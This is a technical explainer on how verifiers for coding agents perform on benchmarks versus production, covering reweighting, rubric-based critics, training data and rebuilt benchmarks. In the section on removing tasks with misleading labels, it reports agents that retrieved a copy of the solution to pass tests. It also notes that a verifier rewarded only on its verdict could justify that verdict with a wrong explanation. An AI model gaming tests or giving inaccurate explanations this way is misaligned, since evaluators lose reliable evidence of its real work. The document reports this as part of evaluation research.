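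Reweighting can make an estimate less precise even when the meaning hasn't changed. In this example, 100 of the 1,000 traces are long and carry 60% of the total weight, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 265 equally weighted traces.

Reweighting also fails if the benchmark has no traces of a kind that occurs in production, because there are no examples to give more weight. Each SWE-Bench Pro task has a single user message, so Slinko and colleagues score the benchmark zero for similarity in length to JetBrains sessions with three or more user messages.

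To estimate the weights, the team trains a classifier to tell production traces from benchmark traces, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a trace a probability c of coming from production, the weight is c / (1 − c). A trace with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The classifier should use features that might affect the outcome, such as length, language and type of task. A classifier trained on the full text may separate the two sets perfectly by a formatting detail, which would make the weights useless.

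The same weights can show how much of a gap comes from input shift. The team recalculates the benchmark AUC, giving each pair of a success and a failure the product of their weights:

weighted AUC = Σ w_s w_f × win(s, f) / Σ w_s w_f

The sums run over all pairs of a success s and a failure f, and win is 1, ½ or 0, as in the ordinary AUC. Suppose the AUC is 0.75 on the benchmark, 0.70 on the weighted benchmark and 0.58 in production. Differences in the chosen features then account for about 0.05 of the 0.17 drop. The other 0.12 comes from a change in meaning, label errors or input differences that the features don't capture.

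### From symptom to cause

A team can begin by measuring the effect of truncation, reweighting the benchmark and breaking the production results down by backbone. These checks take the least work because they need no new labels. Human review takes more work, so it is best kept for the part of the gap that these checks leave unexplained.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| AUC holds up, but precision and calibration change | Base-rate shift | Adjust the scores to the production success rate and check whether calibration recovers |
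| AUC is low mainly on traces longer than the verifier's window | Truncation | Remove the opening from benchmark traces and see whether AUC falls by a similar amount |
| AUC is good on production segments that resemble benchmark runs and poor on the rest | Input shift | Reweight the benchmark towards production and see whether its AUC falls to the production level |
| AUC is reasonable within each backbone but poor when they are combined | A preference for one backbone's style | Compare average scores for work of equal quality from different backbones |
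| AUC is low against merges or survival but higher against human verdicts on the same segments | Errors in the proxy | Estimate the proxy's error rates from the human verdicts and see whether they account for the difference |
| A behaviour predicts failure in single-segment pull requests but not in longer ones | Later segments repair the work and share the label | Have people judge each segment as it stood when the agent finished |
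| Reviewers find correct patches among the benchmark failures, or bugs among its successes | Errors in the benchmark's tests | Relabel a random sample and recalculate the benchmark AUC |
| AUC stays low on production segments that resemble benchmark runs, even against human verdicts | A changed meaning of success | Have the company's engineers judge benchmark patches, and compare the verifier's AUC against their verdicts with its AUC against the test results |

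## Training on production traces when few have outcomes

If success means something different in production, a verifier has to learn that meaning from production labels, but OpenHands had labels for only a small share of its segments. Wang and colleagues therefore used semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. A language model marks which behaviours from a fixed list appear in each segment. The critic then learns to predict those marks for all segments, and to predict the outcome for the few that have one.

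This method produced the critic with the highest production AUC, 0.69. But three of the four critics trained this way did worse on production outcomes than critics trained on outcomes alone. The largest gains were on SWE-bench, and much of that improvement may come from the critics distinguishing a stronger backbone from a weaker one.

### Marking behaviour on every segment

Critic Rubrics, the list of behaviours, has 24 features. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's work, such as insufficient testing or scope creep (adding things nobody asked for). Nine describe the user's reply, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. The other two record infrastructure problems, one for those with outside causes, such as an outage, and one for those the agent created. Each feature is either present or absent, except the user's overall sentiment, which can be positive, negative or neutral.

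OpenAI's o3 model marks the features, using a prompt that contains the conversation and a definition of each feature. The prompt instructs o3 to mark a feature only on specific evidence, to back each mark with a short quotation or other detail from the trace, and to answer no when uncertain. If the user replied, o3 also reads the reply; otherwise, it gets a second prompt that leaves out the questions about replies.

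Suppose the agent fixes the duration bug but adds the unrequested helper for fractional hours, and the user then asks it to remove the helper. o3 should mark scope creep and a removal request. It should leave insufficient testing unmarked, because the agent ran the project's tests.

The prompt contains no merge or survival data, so o3 can mark segments whose outcome nobody knows, and it can't invent a fault to explain a failure it has been told about. Hu and Chong instead prepare training examples for their own verifier by giving a language model one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue and asking it to explain what made the difference. This may produce more specific explanations, but it requires two attempts with known results, which are rare in production.

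In a timing test on ten segments, o3 averaged 17 seconds per segment. At that rate, marking all 151,837 segments one after another would take about 30 days, though a team can run many requests at once. The trained critic produces the same kind of marks in about one second, which is fast enough for a live session.

### Learning the marks and the outcome together

The critic has one output for success and others for the rubric features, all built on the same network. Training on a segment's rubric marks therefore changes the representation that the success output uses, even when the segment has no outcome.

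The loss below is a reconstruction from their description, not a formula copied from the paper. Its main ingredient is binary cross-entropy, which OpenHands names as the training loss for the critic it released. For a label t of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability p,

ℓ(t, p) = −[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is small when the prediction is close to the label and large when the critic is confidently wrong. For one segment, the total is

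L = m × ℓ(y, p) + λ × Σ_k a_k ℓ(r_k, q_k) / Σ_k a_k

y is the outcome and p is the predicted probability of success. For rubric feature k, r_k is o3's mark and q_k is the critic's prediction. The masks m and a_k are 1 where a label exists and 0 otherwise, so a missing label adds nothing to the loss. λ sets the weight of the rubric features relative to the outcome. User sentiment would need a three-way version of ℓ.

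The table shows the calculation for two segments, with three features and λ = 1. The first segment is the duration fix with the unwanted helper. Its survival is 0.7, so it counts as a failure if success requires every line to survive. In the second, the agent writes code for a new feature without running it, and the user neither replies nor commits the code.

| Target | Labelled segment | Unlabelled segment |
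|---|---|---|
| Success | No, predicted 0.79: loss 1.56 | No label: loss 0 |
| Scope creep | Present, predicted 0.40: loss 0.92 | Absent, predicted 0.10: loss 0.11 |
| Insufficient testing | Absent, predicted 0.20: loss 0.22 | Present, predicted 0.30: loss 1.20 |
| Removal request | Present, predicted 0.10: loss 2.30 | No reply: left out |
| Mean loss on rubric features | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Total | 2.71 | 0.65 |

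Training on the first segment lowers the critic's success score for similar traces. The second segment teaches the critic to recognize untested code, but only labelled segments can teach it whether users reject such code.

The training data has 150,290 production segments with at least 15 rubric marks each, but only 4,266 survival labels, which is more than 500 marks per label. It also includes the 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories, so about half of the success labels for the survival-trained critics still come from unit tests.

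### Predicting the user's reply

The critic has to score the work as soon as the agent finishes, before the user replies, so the reply can't be part of its input. But the logs contain the reply by the time OpenHands trains a critic, and o3 can turn it into a label. The critic then learns to estimate, from the trace alone, how likely the user is to ask for the work to be undone. Merges and code survival can also be labels but not inputs, because they become known only after the segment ends.

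Including the reply in the training input would defeat this. The critic could predict a removal request from the words "please remove the helper", but the reply would not be available when the critic scores a live session.

This is still learning from old logs. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents mostly use user feedback this way, extracting it from past sessions for the next round of training.

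The released critic's interface shows users a success score that they can expand to see likely problems and likely follow-up patterns, according to OpenHands' documentation page *Critic*. But no published evidence shows that the forecasts of user replies are accurate. Wang and colleagues report that the critic predicts o3's marks with a mean AUC of 0.78, a mean that covers only the 13 agent features and the two infrastructure features. Removal requests would be the most useful reply to forecast because they have the strongest link to failure, but they are rare, and Wang and colleagues had only 193 for their analysis of outcomes.

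### Effects on production AUC

Wang and colleagues trained critics with and without rubric features, and tried three ways of turning code survival into a training target. The last column of the table gives Best@8, which is how often the attempt the critic ranks highest out of eight succeeds. It is measured on the 148 SWE-bench tasks with mixed outcomes, where choosing an attempt at random succeeds 57.9% of the time.

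| Outcome used in training | Rubric features | Production AUC | Best@8 on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | No | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge | Yes | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | No | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival, success if all lines remain | Yes | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival, success if at least half remain | Yes | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival, predicted as a number | Yes | 0.51 | 45.6% |

Adding rubric features raised production AUC in one of four cases, from 0.65 to 0.69, and lowered it in the other three. The two largest drops, to 0.54 and 0.51, are too big to attribute to chance.

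The gain of 0.04 is less certain. Both critics scored the same segments, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.01 to 0.07 when all segments are independent, and −0.01 to 0.09 when segments from the same conversation are completely dependent. The corresponding intervals for the drop of 0.06 on merges are 0.03 to 0.09 and roughly 0 to 0.12. The evidence that rubric features hurt on merges is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that they help on survival.

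It also isn't clear that the rubric features produced the gain. A critic trained only on outcomes can use only the segments that have them, whereas the rubric critic also trains on more than 140,000 other production traces. That extra data might have helped even if the critic had been trained to predict something other than the rubric features. The published results also don't show which cut-off the outcome-only critic used. If it was the half-survival rule, its comparison with the 0.69 critic involves two changes at once.

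A team with its own data could separate these effects by training three critics with the same cut-off:

1. The first learns only outcomes, from the labelled segments.
2. The second learns outcomes and rubric features, but only from the labelled segments.
3. The third learns both, and also learns rubric features from the unlabelled segments.

If the second version beats the first, the rubric features are useful on their own. If the third beats the second, the unlabelled traces also help. The team should train each version with several random seeds and score them all on the same test labels, because differences of a few hundredths could otherwise come from random variation between training runs.

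#### Why the cut-off might matter

All three survival-trained rubric critics used the same traces and marks, yet their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues don't test why, but the duration segment suggests one possible reason. The user removed the helper, so o3 marks scope creep and a removal request. The strict rule labels the segment a failure, which agrees with the marks, but the half-survival rule labels it a success, so a critic trained on that rule learns to associate the same faults with good work.

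The half-survival rule also leaves fewer failures to learn from, because it counts some of the strict rule's failures as successes. Even under the strict rule, there are at most about 1,180 failures, since at least 72% of the survival-labelled training segments kept all their code.

Predicting survival as a number has a different weakness because it can make the outcome loss very small. In the worked example, the critic's score is 0.79 and the segment's survival is 0.7, so the squared error is only 0.008, compared with a cross-entropy loss of 1.56 under the strict rule. If the losses on the rubric features stay the same size, they could dominate training, and the success output would learn little. Giving the outcome loss more weight might fix this.

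In this experiment, regression on code survival did poorly, and the strict yes-or-no label was more useful. This is a reason for caution about finer-grained labels. *The Verification Horizon* argues that better rewards should capture levels of quality, which a simple pass or fail can't distinguish. Code survival appears to capture them because it can take any value between 0 and 1, but a count of lines is only a rough guide to quality.

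Part of the gap between the strict and half-survival critics could also come from how they were evaluated. It's unclear from the results whether both were scored against the same definition of success. If each was scored against the definition it was trained on, their AUCs aren't directly comparable. Rescoring both critics against both sets of labels would show whether the evaluation contributed to the gap, without any new training.

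### Effects on SWE-bench selection

Rubric features helped far more on SWE-bench. They raised Best@8 from 63.6% to 73.8% with strict survival labels, and from 57.1% to 72.1% with merge labels. If the survival-trained critics with and without rubric features made independent choices, the 95% interval for the survival gain would be about 0 to 21 percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation because rubric features also helped with merge labels.

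The gain of 10.2 points is about 15 tasks. Across what appear to be all 500 tasks, a random choice from eight attempts succeeds 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the critic without rubric features and 77.8% for the critic with them. The rubric critic's score stayed between 77.8% and 78.4% across five versions saved from step 2,000 to the end of training at step 9,658. All five come from a single training run, so they don't show how much a second run would differ.

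The choice of outcome label made little difference to selection on SWE-bench. The three rubric critics with yes-or-no labels all had a Best@8 between 72% and 74%, even though their production AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. A critic can therefore choose well among attempts on SWE-bench while barely separating success from failure in production.

This may be because two of the rubric features, incomplete work and insufficient testing, are strong signs of failure on SWE-bench but almost useless ones in production. Teaching a critic to recognize them should help it predict test results but is less likely to help it predict what users keep.

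### From Sonnet to Opus

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critics worked equally well on different backbones. The table shows each critic's gain or loss relative to a random choice, in percentage points.

| Critic | Best of 4 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best of 4 by Claude Opus 4.5 | Best of 8 from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Rubric features, all lines must remain | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
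| Rubric features, half must remain | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Rubric features, survival as a number | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a critic trained only on a few outcomes learns cues specific to one backbone, while rubric features help it learn about behaviour that matters on any backbone. The first claim has reasonable support. The outcome-only critic's results differ by 15 points between Sonnet and Opus, and each result has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

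The second half is weaker, because the best rubric critic's gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points are both within about one standard error of zero. The critic with half-survival labels did slightly worse than random on Opus, although the paper claims that rubric-trained critics gain on both backbones. Rubric features seem to prevent the large loss on Opus, but they may not make the critic much better than a random choice on either model.

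#### Why is the combined gain so large?

The best rubric critic gains 3.9 points when it chooses among Sonnet's attempts, 2.6 among Opus's, and 15.9 among both together. Having eight attempts instead of four is unlikely to account for such a jump, but a tendency to score Opus's attempts higher could.

The benchmark-only critic's losses fitted a preference for Sonnet, on the assumption that Sonnet's attempts succeed on 45% of the 148 mixed-outcome tasks and Opus's on 71%. Now suppose a critic has the opposite preference. It picks an Opus attempt whenever there is one and otherwise chooses at random. With two attempts drawn from the eight, at least one is by Opus 11 times in 14, so the critic's success rate is

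(11/14) × 71% + (3/14) × 45% = 65.4%

| Attempts | Always prefer Opus (estimate) | Rubric features, all lines must remain | Rubric features, half must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.4% | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

A critic that knew only which model had done the work would come within 3 points of both rubric critics at every number of attempts. The 45% and 71% are still estimates, but they now fit both the critic that lost 12.3 points and the ones that gained about 15.

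Preferring Opus is reasonable if Opus does better work, and the critic may use the rubric features to identify that work. But a team can choose Opus without a critic. By the same estimates, a single Opus attempt would solve about 77% of all 500 tasks, almost as many as the best rubric critic's choice from eight attempts (77.8%). For a team that uses one backbone, the relevant gains are 2.6 and 3.9 points.

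OpenHands could check this explanation by reporting how often each critic picks an Opus attempt and how often each backbone succeeds on the 148 tasks. If the critic picks Opus about half the time, the explanation is wrong, and the critic's combined gain comes from skill at comparing attempts.

Both backbones are Anthropic models from 2025, and both ran in the OpenHands scaffold, so even a clear success on both would have been limited evidence about other models or scaffolds.

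### Are the rubric labels right?

Wang and colleagues don't report checking o3's marks against human judgement. The mean AUC of 0.78 measures how well the critic imitates o3, and a perfect imitation would include o3's mistakes. The team also describes the test set as 1,547 segments, but the counts and percentages it gives for individual features imply about 3,550.

The critic predicts some features better than others. Its AUC is 0.94 for looping, which is visible in the trace as a repeated action, but 0.70 for both scope creep and failure to follow instructions, which depend on what the user wanted.

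The instruction feature needs the closest check. o3 marked 40% of the test segments as failing to follow an instruction, even though it was instructed to answer no when in doubt. In production, segments with this mark succeeded only about 1 percentage point less often than those without it. Perhaps users forgive most departures from their instructions, or perhaps o3 counts trivial ones, such as breaking a formatting rule in the system prompt that the user never saw. Finding out which would require reading the segments.

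Automatic labels can be quite inaccurate, as the user-pushback labels in *SWE-chat* are. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automatic rubric scoring in general is accurate.

The marks may also be inconsistent across segments, because a user's complaint points o3 to a problem it would otherwise have to find in the trace. o3 could therefore record a feature less often in abandoned sessions even if the agent behaved no better in them. The critic would then partly learn to predict whether users complain.

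A team that copies the method can check the marks before training on them. For each important feature, two people judge 50 segments that o3 marked and 50 that it didn't, without seeing o3's answers. If they agree with 40 of the 50 positive marks, the 95% interval for the share of positive marks that are correct is about 67% to 89%, which is precise enough to identify a feature that is mostly noise. The team should do this separately for segments with and without a reply, and drop or redefine any feature on which the two people often disagree.

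### What has happened to the critic since

OpenHands has put the critic into its products and switches it on automatically for people who use its own model provider, but calls the feature highly experimental. The released weights have 25 rubric outputs, one more than the paper describes, so the paper's results may not apply exactly to the released critic. Hugging Face lists only 22 downloads of the model in a month, though most users would reach the critic through OpenHands' hosted service.

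*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) reports high accuracy for the critic in predicting production outcomes but gives no figure, and accuracy alone wouldn't show that the critic separates successes from failures. The post's numbers from six months of production use, including a 58% fall in the average time to merge, are for a separate bot that reviews pull requests, so they provide no evidence about the critic.

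Researchers outside OpenHands have cited the rubrics more often than tested them. Hu and Chong include Critic Rubrics in their survey of existing verifiers and plan to compare their own model with methods of each type, but haven't yet done so.

*Before the Rollout Ends* also uses rubrics, but a language model writes the criteria for each task, one at a time, and can change a criterion's weight as the run proceeds. It is instructed not to replace a precise distinction with a broad, generic one. Task-specific criteria could catch problems that a fixed list doesn't cover, such as an agent that handles hours correctly but ignores a bare number of minutes. The advantage of a fixed list is that each feature means the same thing on every segment, at least in principle, so a team can count how often it occurs and test whether it predicts the outcome. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds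 of rubric on production outcomes.

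## Making benchmark training carry further

A team with few production labels can still change what its verifier learns from benchmarks. It can train on more varied trajectories, remove tasks with unreliable tests, use tasks rebuilt from real sessions, or have a language model write separate criteria for each request. Most of these address input shift or errors in the benchmark's labels. They add little information about what users want, so they are less likely to help if success means something different in production.

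The experiments behind these measures use benchmarks or simulated sessions, and none tests a verifier against merges, code survival or live users' verdicts.

### More varied training data

The most systematic evidence comes from Shum and colleagues, who varied the training data for SWE-RM one property at a time. They tested each version on SWE-bench Verified, using 32 attempts per task from each of two backbone models. In a single attempt, the backbones Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max solve 51.6% and 67.0% of the tasks, respectively.

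Verifiers got better at choosing among attempts as the training set grew to about 25,000 trajectories, but growing it further to 100,000 added little. Calibration benefited more from additional data. A verifier trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. A team therefore needs less data if it only wants to choose among attempts than if it wants to read the score as a probability.

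Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the total fixed. Two successes for every failure gave the highest AUC on both backbones (0.805 on Flash and 0.755 on Max, compared with 0.782 and 0.734 for an equal mix). It also gave the lowest calibration error.

Part of the calibration result is probably a base-rate effect. In a 2:1 mix, 67% of the examples are successes, which matches Max's success rate. In a 1:8 mix, only 11% are, so a verifier that had learned this rate would score Max's attempts about 0.56 too low on average, close to the measured ECE of 0.541. But if this were the full explanation, an equal mix would have given the best calibration on Flash, and it didn't.

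A 2:1 ratio therefore does not always produce good calibration. If the team knows the production success rate, it can correct the scores without retraining. For a verifier trained at 2:1 and used where half of all sessions succeed, the correction halves the odds, so a score of 0.79 becomes 0.65.

#### Training on several backbones

Training a verifier on trajectories from different agents addresses one kind of input shift, a change in the agent's underlying model. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on trajectories from the Qwen model that the verifiers would later judge, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from both. All the trajectories came from SWE-rebench, an automatically collected set of tasks.

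| Training trajectories | AUC on Flash | AUC on Max | ECE on Flash | ECE on Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Qwen model | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

The mixture raised AUC by about 0.02 on both backbones. It didn't improve selection on Max, although the three results there differ by only four tasks.

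A verifier trained only on Claude's attempts ranked Qwen's attempts almost as well as one trained on Qwen's own. Its calibration on Max was much worse, so a team that changes its backbone should at least recheck its score thresholds. The finished SWE-RM also had an AUC of 0.748 on OpenHands-LM-32B, a backbone not used for its training data.

This is encouraging, but the AUCs are pooled over 500 tasks, so they mostly compare attempts at different tasks. A verifier's ability to tell which tasks are hard may transfer more easily than its ability to judge the work. Shum and colleagues also scored each backbone separately, so their results can't show whether mixed training stops a verifier from favouring one backbone over another, a bias that seems to have hurt OpenHands' benchmark-only critic.

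#### Training on several task sources

Mixing task sources had less consistent effects. SWE-rebench alone gave a higher AUC than any mixture, at 0.814 on Flash and 0.774 on Max. But two weaker sources did better when combined. On Flash, SWE-Gym alone gave 0.776 and SWE-smith, which creates tasks by breaking working code, gave 0.781, while the two together gave 0.813.

So variety can make up for weak sources, but adding weak sources to a strong one may not help. The final SWE-RM uses mainly SWE-rebench, with some data from the other two for calibration and size. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, so these results are poor evidence of how a verifier trained on a mixture would perform on a TypeScript application.

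#### Reading the whole trace

Shum and colleagues varied how many tokens the verifier could read, and measured best-of-32 selection on Max.

| Maximum length | Trajectories that fit | Success rate of selected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 tokens | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 tokens | 100% | 74.4% |

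At 16,000 tokens the verifier could score almost no attempts, and selection did no better than a single attempt. Most of the later gain came from the verifier being able to score more attempts. The step from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens is harder to explain. It made only another 0.5% of trajectories readable, or about 80 of 16,000, yet selection solved seven more tasks. Some of that gain may be chance.

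A longer context window is the change most likely to help in production, because a verifier can't judge the work without the request. OpenHands' critic cuts off the start of more than a tenth of production segments, but a longer window would probably raise its AUC by only a few hundredths.

### More labels and a written analysis

Hu and Chong trained SWE-CRITIX on far more trajectories than most earlier verifiers, and had it write an analysis before each verdict. They first trained it to imitate explanations that GPT-5.5 had written for 10,390 trajectories. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 109,000 more, with a reward of +1 when its verdict agreed with the unit tests and −1 when it didn't.

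Training on the explanations alone raised accuracy from 57% to 66%, which is no better than answering yes every time. But it did teach the model to answer no, since the untrained model had recognized only 51 of 14,704 failures. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 78%.

Results differ greatly between the three sources of test tasks, which the overall figures don't show. The last column below is the AUC of the final model's yes-or-no verdicts, which is the average of the share of successes it accepted and the share of failures it rejected.

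| Task source | Always yes | After explanations | Final accuracy | AUC of final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 52% | 62% | 0.60 |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 71% | 78% | 0.78 |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 66% | 82% | 0.76 |
| All | 66% | 66% | 78% | 0.75 |

On R2E-Gym, the final model was less accurate than always answering yes. Its AUC shows that it could still tell successes from failures to some extent, but much less well than on the other two sources.

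Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym supplied too little training data. But SWE-rebench has fewer than half as many test trajectories as SWE-smith, and the verifier did at least as well on it. If the training set had roughly the same mix of sources as the test set, the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. R2E-Gym's tests might be less reliable, or its failures might be harder to see in a trace.

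Whatever the cause, this result is a reason to worry about input shift. The AUC was 0.18 lower on R2E-Gym than on SWE-rebench, even though the training data included R2E-Gym tasks and the backbone and scaffold were the same throughout. A live session could differ from the training data in its backbone, scaffold and tasks. Hu and Chong plan to add trajectories from other models and scaffolds, which would make it possible to test whether variety helps.

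The written analysis could also be useful in production because reviewers can check its claims. They can check in a minute whether the agent "missed the second call site", but they can't check a bare score of 0.31. But Hu and Chong haven't yet assessed whether the analyses are accurate. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a model could earn it with a wrong explanation.

### Removing tasks with misleading labels

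More data won't help if the labels have systematic errors. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a filter for tasks whose instructions and tests disagree. Examples include an instruction that refers to a private Slack discussion and a test that requires the output to reproduce the original developer's typo.

The filter is an agent that reads the task description, explores the repository, runs commands and inspects the tests. It judges whether the description contains enough information to do the work, and whether the tests check what it requires. A vote across several runs determines each answer.

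The Qwen team compared these judgments with human ones. The version below that was also given the developer's fix was the best overall at detecting whether instructions and tests agree.

| Version of the filter | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
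| With worked examples and the developer's fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

If precision refers to the tasks that the filter approves, as the names of the criteria suggest, then about a quarter of the tasks approved for matching tests still have tests that don't match. The comparison was also small, since the recall figures all fit a test set with 47 properly matched tasks. If that count is right, the last version approved 41 of them and 13 others by mistake, and the versions differ by only a few tasks.

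A team with plenty of tasks should care more about precision than recall, because it can lose some good tasks and still have enough. Such a team should choose the version with examples but without the fix.

Filtering matters most for tasks that no agent solves. The Qwen team found that these tasks had poor instructions or tests much more often than tasks that agents usually solve. If a test rejects every correct patch, those patches enter the training data as failures, and the verifier learns to penalize correct work.

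A label can also be wrong when the task is fine. In 4.3% of the Qwen team's runs, the agent retrieved a copy of the solution instead of working it out. Those runs passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. A verifier trained on the results could learn that looking up the answer is a sign of success. A user's new bug usually has no published answer, so the team should remove such runs or label them separately.

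The evidence that filtering improves training comes from agents. When the Qwen team trained an agent by reinforcement learning on filtered tasks, the agent did better on two SWE-bench variants and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. A verifier would probably benefit too, since it learns from the same test results. But even a perfect filter would only make the labels match the written instruction, so the verifier still wouldn't learn unwritten preferences, such as a user's preference for a one-line fix.

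### Benchmarks rebuilt from real sessions

Another approach is to make the benchmark tasks more like production. This means taking a request that someone really made, restoring the code to its state at the time, and having new agents attempt it. Several agents can attempt the same request, so their attempts can be compared with each other, which is usually impossible with production logs.

#### Keeping tests as the standard

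Meta's version preserves the most of the original request. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark, called ProdCodeBench in the paper's first version, from conversations between Meta's developers and a coding assistant. It keeps the developer's exact prompt and the change that the company merged as a result. It drops any change that came from more than one conversation, so that it's clear which request produced which code.

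Meta's search tools and compilers work only with recent versions of its huge shared repository, so the old code can't simply be restored. Each task instead starts from the current code with one merged change reversed. The success criterion is a set of existing tests that fail without the change and pass with it. A language model first discards tests unrelated to the change. The system then runs each remaining test three times on the reversed code and counts only the third result, because early runs often fail for reasons such as a sandbox that hasn't started properly.

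The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 prompts, most of them about code in Hack, Meta's programming language. No type of task makes up more than a quarter of the set. Five frontier models each solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. The tasks are private, but Meta has published its prompts and annotation rules so that other companies can repeat the process.

Slinko and colleagues' SWE-TaskFlow method takes existing benchmark tasks and makes the conversation more like the long JetBrains sessions they measured. A language model splits each issue into three messages without adding or losing any requirement. The method can also insert up to three questions about how the code works, each with a hidden reference answer that a script has checked against the repository.

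To measure the resemblance, Slinko and colleagues compare the benchmark with real sessions on the number of messages (L), the types of request (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R):

alignment = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

Each S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the three parts, so a complete mismatch in one makes the alignment 0, however well the others match. Splitting the issues gave an alignment of 59.6, and adding well-placed questions raised it to 77.8.

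On 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the issue roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on how many tasks they solved. A team can test for input shift by scoring the split and original runs with its verifier. Both versions use the same final tests, so if AUC falls on the split version, the cause is the form of the conversation or the way agents respond to it. Slinko and colleagues have published the tasks and the agents' trajectories, so this experiment needs no private data.

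#### Replacing tests with rubrics

Tests can't judge much of what people ask for, so some rebuilt benchmarks have a language model grade the work against a written rubric. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) selected 129 tasks from 20,000 traces of an online coding service, aiming for a mix of requests like the service's.

The traces didn't include a full copy of the user's files. Recovery agents piece the files together from what the original agent read and edited, and fill gaps by inference or from public sources. To check the result, the system replays the original tool calls and compares each output with the recorded one. Agreement averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the restored workspaces. Some tasks still lacked essential files after this review.

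An agent then gets one request, with no user to answer questions or object. A language model scores its work from 0 to 2 on 11 criteria. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. Shi and colleagues report that the model agreed with the human reference on whether work was usable (scored above zero) 93.0% of the time, about as often as human annotators did. Most of the agents' total scores were above 75% of the maximum, so zeros were probably uncommon, and a judge could agree often by rarely giving one.

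Giving agents feedback based on the rubric and letting them revise their work raised scores by an average of 10 percentage points. Repeating the original request without feedback helped less. But the feedback and the scores came from the same rubric, so the gain shows that agents can satisfy the rubric. It doesn't necessarily show that users would prefer the result.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the user. It converts 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks, 48 of them from *SWE-chat*. Each task begins with the original user's first message. After every turn by the new agent, a language model playing the user receives a summary of what the agent did, along with the original user's goals and the circumstances in which that user spoke up. It can stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to look at something outside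 the code.

In the duration example, the original user looked at the first patch and asked for `"1h 30"` to work too. The simulated user would make the same request if the new agent's patch didn't handle the space, but could stay silent if it did. Replaying the old message when the patch already handles the space would confuse the agent and make the session less realistic.

A second language model scores the final code against a weighted list of goals that is fixed before any agent attempts the task. A run succeeds if it scores at least 0.85. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 63% of its runs.

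The code from the original sessions didn't always pass either. Only 73 of the 93 recoverable patches (78%) reached 0.85. About 35% of the missed goals were things a patch can't show, such as diagnosing the cause before editing or answering the user's question. Other patches were incomplete because the original work had spanned several commits, and a few contained mistakes. So a failure on this benchmark doesn't always mean the user would have rejected the code.

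*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) relies less on recorded sessions. Its 16 scenarios come from interviews with programmers about what they had done that day or the day before, and from anonymized summaries of product use. Each scenario is run once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a rude one. Language models score the whole trajectory on its result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, pleasantness and use of tools. Tests and other formal checks supply a sixth score.

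Across 15 agents, the reviewers' score for the result correlated at 0.65 with the formal checks, so the two evidently measure somewhat different things. It is unclear which is closer to a user's opinion, because Podivilov and colleagues compared their reviewers with people only in small, informal experiments and left a proper study of agreement for later.

#### What simulation leaves out

A simulated user can sound real without making the decisions a real user would. Wu and colleagues asked four people to tell real users from simulated ones, and the participants mistook the simulation for the real user 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. This shows that the simulated messages sound right, but a verifier has to predict whether the real user would accept a patch, and the result doesn't show that the simulated user would make the same decision.

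The simulator's messages also covered only 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, depending on the agent. It can't interrupt an agent in the middle of a turn, edit the code or see how an interface looks. It has information only about what the user cared about in the original session, so if a new agent makes a mistake that the first one didn't, such as deleting a configuration file, the simulator has no record of how the user would have reacted.

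Selection removes other kinds of work. Wu and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of sessions, those with clear goals, recoverable code and concrete results. Jha and colleagues kept only requests that led to merged code, so neither set can represent the vague or abandoned work that also lacks labels in production logs.

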